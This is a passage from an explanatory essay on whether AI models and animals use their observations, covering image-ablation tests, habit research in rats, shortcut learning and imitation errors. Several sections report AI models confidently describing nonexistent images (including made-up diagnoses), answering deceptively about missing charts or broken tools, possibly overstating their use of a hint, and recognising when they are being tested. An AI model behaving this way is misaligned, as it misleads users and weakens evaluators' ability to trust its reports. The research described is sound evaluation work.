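The team then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it. The original messages could no longer help the other agent, yet the mutual information was 0.198, unchanged within the margin of error. The correlation was a by-product of the network's design, in which the same internal layers produced both the message and the action. When the team used separate networks for the two, the mutual information fell to 0.028.

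The researchers also tested listening directly by changing a message and measuring how the other agent's action probabilities responded. The effect was negligible in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. Ignoring the messages was reasonable because the agents could predict each other's actions about as well from the payoff table alone.

Similarly, when a language model accurately summarizes its search results, the summary is evidence of signalling. To test whether the model's final decision depends on the summary, we have to change the summary and see whether the decision changes.

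Lowe and colleagues also warn against setting all the messages to zero after training, because neural networks can fail on inputs unlike their training inputs. Performance may then drop even if the messages contained nothing useful, as with the driver who stops at a dark lamp.

### Answering questions about missing images

The best-known deletion tests on current AI models come from *Mirage*, by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026). They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, licence plates and paintings, and sent them to leading models without the images. The prompts did not mention that the images were missing. GPT-5 then checked whether each answer acknowledged the missing image or expressed any uncertainty.

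The models confidently described nonexistent images in over 60% of cases on average. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was Texas plate BYR 3342. When the team added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described nonexistent images in 90% to 100% of cases. The problem was less frequent in the companies' own chat interfaces, but it returned at similar rates when the prompt stated that there was an attachment.

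Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that listed one attachment when there was none. Overall, the model diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings and refused to diagnose. If a patient's upload fails, the model may therefore report a serious illness instead of asking for the image again.

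The team also ran four leading models on six established benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with and without the images. They define a mirage score as

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks tended to be at the high end.

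To test how far text alone could go, the team took a language model with 3 billion parameters and no ability to process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark with the X-rays removed. On questions held out from training, it scored higher than every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on the benchmark's own style of question gave it an advantage, but a test on which a model can get the top score without the X-rays is still a poor measure of the ability to read them.

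### What the mirage score measures

A high mirage score does not prove that a model ignores images when it has them. The driver who follows the lamp first and the clock second would have a mirage score of 100%. Similarly, a model might read every image carefully and use clues in the question only when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues write that they "do not claim that models never use images".

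The score also doesn't show how many answers the images changed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with images and 60 right without them, for a mirage score of 75%. The score would be the same whether the images corrected 20 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 40 and spoiled 20, changing 60 answers in total.

Even a model that depends completely on images can score above zero. Random guessing is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, so a model that gets 90% with images and guesses without them has a mirage score of 56%.

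The result of testing a model without images depends as much on the questions as on the model. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that models averaged about 95% on ordinary questions after the researchers replaced every image with noise. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions written directly from the image to give away as little as possible, and accuracy without images fell sharply. A high score without images is therefore mainly evidence that the benchmark does not require them.

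Some of the best evidence that models do use images comes from *Mirage* itself. Asadi and colleagues took three benchmarks and removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1 had got all of the remaining questions wrong without images, but with them it correctly answered 67% of those from MMMU-Pro, a test of college subjects, so the images must have made a large difference. On the remaining microscopy questions, it was right only 15% of the time with images, below the 20% expected from guessing randomly among five options. The same model can therefore depend on images in one field and gain almost nothing from them in another.

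Researchers have also looked for signs of the problem inside models while an image is present. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, with and without the image, and not mirage-like if the model said it could not answer without the image. They trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activity. On pairs of near-identical questions with opposite labels, a linear classifier was right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

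This is suggestive, but the labels have the same weakness as the mirage score, since a model can reach the same answer in two ways. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their label a proxy. They propose that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false internal picture, and they leave it to later work to test whether these causes are separate.

### Missing images and broken tools at OpenAI

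OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, includes two similar tests. In one, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measured how often the model responded deceptively, for example by answering as though it had seen the chart. In the other, OpenAI broke the model's browsing tools and gave it questions that required web browsing.

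| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Broken browsing tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |

The older model, o3, gave a deceptive response to 87% of the questions with missing charts, while its successor did so for 9%. OpenAI had trained the newer model on tasks that were partly or completely impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not finish them. In some tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes. In others, it removed something essential from the request, such as the image the user was asking about.

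This is a substantial improvement in honesty about missing inputs, and it shows that developers can train the behaviour. But the tests closely resemble the training, and they measure only whether a model notices that an input is absent. A model could learn to recognize a missing chart or an error code and still ignore a chart that is present or a search result that contradicts it, just as the second driver reacts when the lamp is dark but ignores its colour when it is lit.

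Ahmed and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they trained models to decline to answer. They showed each training question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same type (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different type, and trained the models to answer only in the first case. When the models lacked valid evidence, they answered as though they had it 45% to 88% of the time before training and 3% to 18% afterwards.

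The training eliminated the problem for blank images. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the right type, which a model can detect only by examining their content. The training also led one model to wrongly decline between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the correct image, across four runs from different random starting points.

Ahmed and colleagues also explain why ordinary training leaves this problem in place. Training penalizes a standard model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct answer. Ignoring the image raises the lowest achievable average penalty by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V carries about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, this increase is close to zero, and training on more questions of the same kind will not help. Ordinary training also contains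 no blank or mismatched images, so the penalty does not determine how the model should respond to them.

For its later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took anonymized conversations typical of real use, had the new model write the last reply, and checked that reply for the deceptive behaviours described in the GPT-5 card. This more realistic test gives a better idea of how often those behaviours happen in practice. It is less useful for finding out what a model does in rare situations, such as when an image is missing, because these turn up in the sample only as often as they do in real conversations.

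The same document describes a test in which the model's reasoning and its final answer gave different results about whether it had used an input. OpenAI gave the model a hint, and the model's written reasoning often mentioned the hint and appeared to use it, but an automated grader judged that the hint had not affected the final answer. OpenAI thinks the grader may have missed subtle effects, but says it is also possible that the model exaggerated its use of the hint.

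Not all the system cards from late 2026 repeat these tests in the same form. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images. A good result there is no evidence of what the model does when an image is missing.

### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently if it detects an ablation. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images under two prompts. The first did not mention the missing image, and the second said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. The model was less accurate in most categories with the second prompt. Benchmark designers often use the second kind of prompt to find questions that do not require an image, so they will miss some of these questions.

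Newer models can also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. It also tracks what it calls metagaming, where a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of just the task. A model that recognizes a blank image as an honesty test could report that the image is missing, but then describe an invented one when a real upload fails.

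Realistic swaps reduce this risk, since another patient's X-ray looks less like a test than a white rectangle does. The experimenter can also avoid asking the model about its evidence. When two runs differ only in a plausible search result, neither contains an obvious sign of the test.

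## Habits in animals and in model-free learning

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have used their own kind of swap, in which they change how much an animal wants its reward but leave what it sees unchanged. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave the rats pellets without requiring a lever press and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets than a control group whose pellets and illness came at separate times. In the final test, the rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came.

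Experimenters withhold the pellets during the test because a rat that received them could learn then that pressing leads to something nasty. Without them, a rat can press less than the control group only by combining two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets make it ill. Rats do press less after moderate training, but Adams reported in 1982 that they carry on pressing after long training. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. They call a response goal-directed if it changes with the value of its outcome, and a habit if it persists after the outcome has lost its value.

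Another procedure, contingency degradation, changes the link between the action and the food without making the food less attractive. Dezfouli and Balleine (2012), in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, ran both tests on the same 32 rats. Half the rats had earned 120 sucrose rewards by pressing a lever, and the other half 360. For the devaluation test, the researchers let some rats fill up on sucrose and others on ordinary chow. Among the moderately trained rats, those full of sucrose pressed less than those full of chow, but there was no significant difference among the overtrained rats.

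After some retraining, half the rats received sucrose every 10 seconds without having to press, but each press delayed the next delivery by 10 seconds, so they did best by not pressing at all. Each of the other rats received sucrose at the same moments as a partner in the first group, regardless of its own presses. When pressing delayed the sucrose, the moderately trained rats learned to press less, but the overtrained rats pressed about as much as those whose presses had no effect.

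### Cached values and computed values

Reinforcement learning offers two ways to work out what an action is worth. A model-free learner stores, or caches, one number for each action in each situation. After each reward r, it moves that number part of the way towards what it has just received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where Q is the cached value and α is the learning rate. (If rewards come several steps later, the learner also counts the cached value of the situation it has reached.)

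Suppose Q starts at 0, α is 0.1 and a pellet is worth 1. After n rewarded presses the cached value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.65 after 10 presses and 0.995 after 50. An experimenter then makes the pellet worth −1 by pairing it with illness while the rat is away from the lever. The cached value of pressing stays at 0.995 because the rat has not pressed. It starts to fall only when presses bring bad pellets, and it drops below zero after seven such presses.

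A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and computes an action's value from these when needed. If a press always produces a pellet, the value of pressing changes from 1 before the illness to −1 afterwards, without any further presses.

Moderately trained rats act like the model-based learner, and overtrained rats act more like the model-free one. But caching alone can't explain the effect of overtraining. Devaluation doesn't change a cached value, whether it is 0.65 after 10 presses or 0.995 after 50, so a rat that relied only on its cache would ignore devaluation in both cases, while a rat that always computed values from outcomes would never ignore it.

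Longer training makes a cached value only slightly slower to reverse. Starting from 0.65, five punished presses are enough instead of seven. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, report that when pressing delivers the devalued food, overtrained rats cut back about as quickly as less trained ones. Relearned cached values probably don't fully explain this, because rats with damage to the brain network for goal-directed control keep pressing for longer under the same conditions.

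### How training could shift control

One solution is that animals have both systems and some way of choosing between them, which researchers call arbitration. Studies of brain damage in rats support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train, while damage to certain other areas, including part of the prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

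Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain takes each action's value from whichever of two systems, model-based or model-free, has the less uncertain estimate. Early in training, this is the model-based system, because it can use a single new experience to revise the value of every action that might lead to the same situation. The model-free system stores a value for each situation and updates it from the value of the next, so the same information spreads backwards one step at a time.

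But looking ahead takes computation, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step adds some error that more experience doesn't remove. Using a cached value avoids this error because it only requires looking up a number. With enough training, the cached estimate for a lever press, which is two steps from the food, therefore becomes more certain than the estimate from looking ahead. The cached estimate then controls behavior, and the rat stops responding to devaluation.

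The model also accounts for two exceptions. Entering the food magazine, the tray where the pellet arrives, is only one step from the reward, so looking ahead adds less error and the action should stay goal-directed. The evidence for this is fairly thin, since the difference in the main experiment was significant only when researchers pooled several groups of rats. The second exception, which is better established, is that rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. In the model, their experience is spread over more situations, so the cache never has enough recent data about any one of them.

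Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, based arbitration on time instead. In their model, an animal works out an action's value from its consequences only if that information is worth more than the reward it could have earned in the meantime. Suppose thinking takes half a second and the animal has been earning 0.1 units of reward per second, so it forgoes 0.05 units by thinking. Early in training, there might be a 20% chance that the action with the highest cached value is really 0.5 units worse than the alternative. Finding out is then worth 0.1 units, so the animal should think. Once training has reduced that chance to 2%, finding out is worth only 0.01 units, so the animal should act on its cached values.

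Keramati and colleagues simulated devaluation after 40 and after 240 training trials. The simulated animal stopped deliberating after about 100 trials, so devaluation changed its behaviour at once in the shorter run but not in the longer one. Similarly, real rats at a maze junction at first pause and look back and forth between the arms, but they do this much less after long training.

This arrangement's weakness is that it estimates the benefit of thinking from the cached values alone. Illness away from the lever doesn't change those values, so nothing prompts the animal to start thinking again. The decision to stop thinking was reasonable given the evidence the animal had, as it is for the capacity-limited policies that Lai and Gershman describe, but that evidence is now out of date.

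The two theories also make different predictions when there are two levers. Keramati and colleagues predict that the animal will keep thinking if the two rewards are about equally good, because a small error in a cached value could change which lever seems better. If one reward is clearly better, pressing should become a habit. In the model of Daw and colleagues, the relative value of the two rewards does not affect which system takes control.

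A separate arbitrator may not be necessary. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, simulated one learner that looks a few steps ahead and uses a cached value for everything after that. They devalued its food after 1 to 40 training sessions, and devaluation had less effect after more sessions. The model quickly learns the immediate consequences of its actions, while the long-run cached value takes many sessions to build up and then counts for more. The overtraining effect therefore shows that the balance between planning and caching can shift, but it does not show that anything in the brain compares the two.

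### Actions that run as a sequence

Arbitration explains the devaluation results better than it explains why rats kept pressing when pressing delayed their sucrose. Cached values should change with that experience. Suppose the cached value of pressing is 0.995 and that of waiting is 0, and now pressing earns 0 and waiting earns 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, seven presses and seven waits bring the values to 0.48 and 0.52, and the learner should start to prefer waiting.

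A much lower learning rate after long training would slow this down. But it could not also explain why overtrained rats ignore devaluation, because they get no feedback during that test, so the learning rate has no effect. Dezfouli and Balleine accept that some other version of model-free learning might explain both results, but they prefer the explanation that practice joins separate actions into a chunk that runs from start to finish.

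Suppose a rat presses a lever that turns on either a light or a tone, with equal probability. If both mean that food is in the magazine, the rat can go there without noticing which came on. If only the light means food, the rat has to check which came on. In an intermediate case, going to the magazine always yields one drop of juice, but after the tone another action would yield two. A rat that always goes to the magazine loses an average of half a drop each time, but saves the time it would have spent deciding.

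In Dezfouli and Balleine's model, a chunk of action a followed by action a′ forms if

E[V(s′) − Q(s′, a′)] < R̄τ.

Here s′ is the situation after the first action, V(s′) is the value of the best action there, R̄ is the average reward per second, and τ is the time saved by not deciding. If a′ is the best action to choose without looking, the left side is exactly the value of information from seeing s′. In their simulations, the time saved is 0.3 seconds, so the rat in the intermediate case should form the chunk only if it earns more than about 1.7 drops per second. Ignoring the tone becomes more attractive as rewards come faster, because the rat then misses more reward each time it pauses to look.

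Once a chunk has formed, the model no longer compares the actions inside it with their alternatives, so the left side stays fixed at its old value. The chunk breaks up only if the average reward falls. If a better action becomes available partway through the sequence, but the old sequence still earns as much as before, the animal keeps repeating the old sequence and never discovers the better action.

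This can produce both effects of overtraining. In the simulations, the agent learned to check the magazine and then press the lever. After 3,000 choices these were still separate actions, and devaluing the food reduced pressing at once. After 9,000 they had joined into a chunk, so each visit to the magazine led to a press, whatever the food was worth and even if pressing delayed it. The agent kept pressing until the average reward had dropped far enough to break the chunk.

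### Three kinds of blindness

An animal can therefore fail to respond to the value of an outcome, to the link between its action and the outcome, or to the stimuli it meets in the middle of a sequence. Only the last of these failures is open-loop in the strict sense defined at the start.

A rat that presses for food it no longer wants may still be responding to everything it can see and hear. No food appears in the test, so the rat isn't ignoring anything in front of it. Similarly, the driver who obeys every traffic light could work entirely from cached values and still be fully closed-loop with respect to the colour. But if the road ahead closed, such a driver would keep going on green until enough wasted trips had lowered the cached value.

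The rats whose pressing delayed their sucrose had evidence of the delay, since the sucrose came sooner when they paused. They needed that evidence to revise their policy, but whether a policy is open-loop depends on how the policy, as it stands, responds to what it observes. A rat can be slow to learn that pressing delays the sucrose and still react to lights and sounds in its cage.

Inside a chunk, by contrast, the next action is the same whether the light or the tone arrives. The best evidence is an experiment that amounts to a counterfactual swap. As Dezfouli and Balleine recount, Matsumoto and colleagues trained monkeys to push three buttons in a fixed order as each one lit up, then changed the position of the third. On the first trial, and sometimes the second, the monkeys pushed the old third button even though a different one was lit. They then adjusted, so the open-loop behaviour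 was brief.

Rats in a T-shaped maze show a similar effect of training. Suppose a rat has learned to turn right for food in the east arm, and the experimenter then rotates the maze so that the rat starts from the opposite side. After moderate training, the rat uses landmarks in the room to head east, which now means turning left, but after overtraining it still turns right.

Practice has this effect only if the order is predictable. In one common test, people or animals press a key to match the position of a cue on a screen. When the cues follow a fixed pattern, responses get faster, and trained monkeys learn to respond before the cue on almost every trial. Responses don't speed up in this way when the order is random, because the subject still needs to see the cue to know which key to press.

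People also carry out sequences of actions without checking what happens in between. Balleine and Dezfouli describe a game in which a player's first choice usually led to one slot machine but occasionally to another, and the player then chose one of the machine's two arms. After a win, players who repeated their first choice tended to choose the same arm again, even when they reached a different machine. They responded in under 379 milliseconds when they completed the sequence and in over 437 milliseconds when they broke it.

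An animal's sequence of actions can still be goal-directed as a whole, even if the individual actions are not. Ostlund and colleagues trained rats to press two levers in one order for one food and in the reverse order for another. When the researchers devalued one of the foods, the rats performed the sequence for that food less often.

Chunking is a less certain explanation for ordinary overtrained lever pressing, because most of the evidence comes from tasks designed around sequences. In a later study of lever pressing, Ostlund's group found that presses followed by a move to the magazine were less sensitive to devaluation than presses on their own. This supports the theory, but the difference was one of degree.

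### Habits without values

Some researchers think that habits don't involve values. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, set out a theory in which an action becomes habitual because the animal has repeated it often, whether or not it was rewarded. Suppose each repetition moves the strength of a habit a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. The strength then reaches 0.65 after 10 repetitions and 0.995 after 50, exactly like the cached value of a press that always produces a pellet, so the two theories can be impossible to tell apart in ordinary training.

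The cached-value and repetition accounts of habit differ when lever presses start to produce bad pellets. Each press then lowers the cached value but slightly strengthens the repetition habit, so in the repetition account some other process has to stop the animal. The repetition account explains more naturally why habits ignore outcomes, but it relies more on goal-directed control.

Nebe and colleagues separated the effects of repetition and reward using two tasks. One varied how often people chose an option independently of how much it was rewarded, and the other gave no rewards. People who had chosen an option more often in training showed stronger habits at test. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) also reports evidence from computational modelling that sequences of actions become habitual through repetition alone.

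A devaluation experiment gives another reason to doubt that habits are simply cached values. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had 90 people play games for gold and silver coins, then announced that the container for one kind was full, making any more of those coins worthless. People who had planned more during training were better at giving up the worthless coins. It made no detectable difference how strongly they had tended to repeat choices that had just been rewarded, which is the mark of model-free learning. Persistence in a devaluation test may therefore reflect weak planning more than a strong reliance on cached values.

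Nebe and colleagues compared six tasks meant to measure habit and found no evidence that the different approaches measure the same thing. None of them was related to people's reports of their habits in daily life. A result from one kind of habit test may therefore not hold for another.

### Do people form habits in the laboratory?

The effect of overtraining is much harder to find in people than in rats. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days to press keys for snacks were less sensitive to devaluation than people who had trained for one day. The study had only 31 participants.

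de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to produce such an effect. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a left or right foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist on that side. One group had 2 training trials for each signal and the other had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that it could no longer give shocks. Longer training did not make people more likely to go on pressing the useless pedal. It had no effect with loud noises instead of shocks either, or in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment.

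Two later research teams also failed to repeat the 2009 result. Most participants in both groups kept responding for the snack they had just eaten their fill of. The teams drew a different conclusion, arguing that the task must be so good at creating habits that a single day is enough.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack even when full, perhaps to save it for later or because they thought collecting more food counted as doing well. The researchers replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Among the 107 people in the main analysis, longer training again had no effect, but this time most people stopped responding for the devalued outcome. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who carried on, and some of them had misunderstood the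 instructions.

The team reanalysed both of the earlier snack studies and found the same relationship. They had not planned this analysis, and a correlation can't show why any one person kept pressing. Still, together with the drop in persistence when money replaced food, it makes a one-day habit an unlikely explanation for most of these people. Similarly, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes an experiment in which a signal for a certain lemonade made people work harder for it. When the researchers made the drink taste foul and people had to drink what they earned straight away, the signal lost this effect. When people could take the bottles home instead, the effect returned in the second half of the test.

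A devaluation test, like any counterfactual swap, therefore works only if the change really calls for a different action. Even then, an animal that persists with the old action may not be acting from habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that the usual test diagnoses a habit when two groups show no difference, and confused or forgetful animals would also show none.

People may still form habits much as rats do but usually have time to overrule them. When forced to answer very quickly, people make well-practised responses that are no longer correct, but the same people answer correctly when they have more time. A small sample, or a test with no time pressure, could easily miss these habits.

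### What carries over to trained networks

Many of the algorithms that train neural networks by reinforcement are model-free. They make rewarded actions more likely, without using predicted outcomes to compute what those actions are worth. If developers change the reward after training, the policy stays the same until training resumes. A rat's cached value for an action would fall after a few bad pellets, but bad outcomes don't change a network's weights once developers have fixed them.

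A network can still respond to a change of value if the change reaches it as an input. Suppose a user tells an assistant that price no longer matters and asks for the fastest flight instead of the cheapest. If the assistant books the cheapest flight whatever the user writes, it is open-loop in the strict sense with respect to that instruction. Insensitivity to value and open-loop control are separate failures in a rat, but they can be the same failure in a system that reads its goals from a prompt. Changing only the stated goal and checking whether the system's behavior changes would detect this failure.

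The theories of arbitration apply less well to neural networks. An animal that acts on habit saves time, but an ordinary network does about the same amount of computation whether or not an input affects its output, so ignoring an input saves nothing unless the score penalizes using it. A penalty for each web search, for instance, would have much the same effect as the penalty for thinking in Keramati and colleagues' model.

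The rat experiments also do not show that more training makes a network ignore its inputs. But as with chunking in animals, a network can safely run a sequence of actions without observations when the next observation hardly ever changes the best action. The fixed maze of *Lights out* meets this condition, and so do repeated drills in which an object never slips from a robot's gripper. Varied training removes it, so the network has to keep using its observations, just as people and monkeys have to keep watching the screen when cues appear in a random order.

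In Dezfouli and Balleine's model, the animal also stops evaluating the individual actions inside a chunk, so they go uncorrected. Most training algorithms score every step, so a network that runs through a routine during training still gets feedback on each action. Designers can remove some of this protection by having a robot choose several movements at once from a single camera image. If the object slips after the first movement, the robot will carry out the rest before it looks again.

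## Shortcuts that leave an observation unused

A robot that looks again before every movement can still fail to use what it sees. If one cue was enough to get the right answer throughout training, its policy may never have learned to use the others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

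In their simplest example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer matched shape, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, because the moons were smaller. Shape, location and pixel count all fit the training pictures, and nothing in those pictures favours shape, the rule people would choose. An ordinary test set can't reveal the problem, because it comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same coincidence.

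Geirhos and colleagues also describe networks that identified cows by the grass around them and failed to recognize a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and could then guess fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Both of these networks need the image, so blanking it would make them look closed-loop. We can detect the failure only by treating the cow or the lungs as a separate input channel and changing that channel alone. A policy that has learned a shortcut responds to its cue, but may be open-loop, or nearly so, with respect to the evidence its designers meant it to use. Collecting more data of the same kind rarely helps, because most cows in a larger collection of photographs also stand on grass.

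### Why an easy cue crowds out a harder one

Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest cue that predicts the right answer, even when other cues predict it too. Researchers call this simplicity bias. One cause appears in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.

Suppose the right answer y is +1 or −1, and the classifier sees two features, x₁ and x₂. It computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives the answer +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)). In training the two features always agree, but one is three times larger: x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. The margin m = yf = 3w₁ + w₂ measures how strongly the classifier favours the right answer. Training lowers the penalty log(1 + e^(−m)) by changing the weights at the rates

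dw₁/dt = 3/(1 + e^m) and dw₂/dt = 1/(1 + e^m).

The weight w₁ always grows three times as fast as w₂, so if both start at zero, w₁ stays equal to 3w₂. The larger feature then contributes 3w₁ = 9w₂ to the margin, nine times the w₂ contributed by the smaller one.

Both rates contain the factor 1/(1 + e^m), which is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong answer. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 by the time the classifier is 99% confident, so learning has slowed to a fiftieth of its original speed. At that point w₂ is 0.46. With only the smaller feature, the same amount of training would have raised w₂ to 2.2.

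If the features conflict after training, the classifier gives the answer that the larger one supports, with 97.5% confidence. If the larger feature is missing, the classifier is only 61% confident in the answer that the smaller one supports. Training for ten times as long raises w₂ to 0.69 but leaves the 9 to 1 split unchanged, so when the features conflict, confidence in the larger feature's answer rises to 99.6%.

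Reversing the smaller feature lowers this classifier's confidence from 99% to 97.5%, so the classifier is not strictly open-loop with respect to that feature. But the reversal never changes its answer while the larger feature is present, so a test that counts only final answers would show no effect.

An engineer could fix this example by rescaling the features, but a deep network learns its features during training, so there are none to rescale in advance. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. (The gradient determines how training changes each weight.) *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea to features of different strengths. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens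 between two features of unequal strength when their learning is coupled, assuming a very wide network and only two classes.

The same paper describes a network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two groups of points on a plane. When the groups' horizontal positions overlapped slightly, the network used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points just enough that horizontal position alone separated the groups, and the network stopped using vertical position. Neither longer training nor several standard methods for preventing overfitting changed this.

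The paper's remedy is to penalize large outputs instead of large weights, so the network gains less from becoming more confident in its strongest feature. With this penalty, the network used both directions again. The penalty would not help in the logistic regression above. Because the features always agree there, every training case pushes the weights in the same ratio of 3 to 1, whatever the penalty on the output. Training cases where the features conflict and the smaller one is right would help, because the classifier gets these wrong until w₂ is more than three times w₁.

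Starvation can also be useful. If the strong feature stays reliable after training, ignoring the weak ones keeps the network from fitting noise.

### Tasks that a policy can do blind

In an extreme case, a policy can do a task without observing anything. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) examined a collection of Atari games used to test learning agents. Each game always started in the same state, and the same moves always led to the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorizing a good sequence of moves, as in the fixed maze of *Lights out*.

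The Brute is an algorithm used to show how well repeating memorized moves can work. It records every game history it has been through, works out which one scored highest, and repeats those moves, occasionally making a random one to look for something better. In an earlier comparison under different scoring rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then introduced sticky actions, which give the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorized list contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network method that chooses moves from the screen image.

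| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The Brute outscored DQN on two of the five games before sticky actions were added. Adding them lowered the Brute's score by at least 62% on every game and DQN's by at most 11%. DQN's scores therefore didn't depend on replaying an exact list of moves, although this doesn't show which parts of the screen it was using.

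Other researchers had tried to prevent memorization by varying the start of the game, for example by making the agent wait for a random number of steps. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after that, so an algorithm like the Brute still does well. Sticky actions add uncertainty throughout the game, so the agent has to keep checking what has happened. *Dopamine* (2018) describes a software framework for reinforcement learning research that uses sticky actions by default.

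Simulated walking is another task that often doesn't require observations, though it seems to. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) moved each joint of a simulated robot along a wave that they could compute in advance. They tuned the waves' roughly one dozen parameters by trial and error. Across five standard tasks, this method did about as well as PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but worse than SAC, another such algorithm. A good score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses its sensors to keep its balance.

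The comparison also shows when ignoring sensors is sensible. Noise in a sensor didn't affect the open-loop walker, but SAC's performance dropped quickly. A SAC policy trained with noise in that sensor learned to ignore it and still walked well. The original SAC policy had come to depend on an input it didn't need, as the hopping robot in Kim and Ha's study did. Random pushes, however, slowed the open-loop walker because it couldn't respond to them.

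On a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, the policy trained with SAC walked at 0.04 metres per second, down from 0.81 in simulation. The open-loop walker reached 0.36, down from 0.55. SAC's jerky movements probably explain much of its drop, so the comparison doesn't clearly show whether sensors help. The open-loop walker also still had a low-level controller that drove each joint towards its planned position, so only the choice of movements was made without sensor readings.

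### Copying the last action

A policy can also base its actions on signs of its own behaviour. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict what an expert did from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical driving policy that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but when it drives, it will brake only if the light is already on. The paper calls this error causal misidentification, because the policy treats an effect of braking as its cause, though most researchers now call it "causal confusion".

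The expert's previous action is a similar cue in almost any recording, because people and machines usually keep doing what they were just doing. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds while a camera records ten frames per second. A policy that repeats the previous action is right in 299 of the 300 frames. It is wrong only in the frame where the light turns green and the driver sets off, but a car controlled by this policy would never leave the red light.

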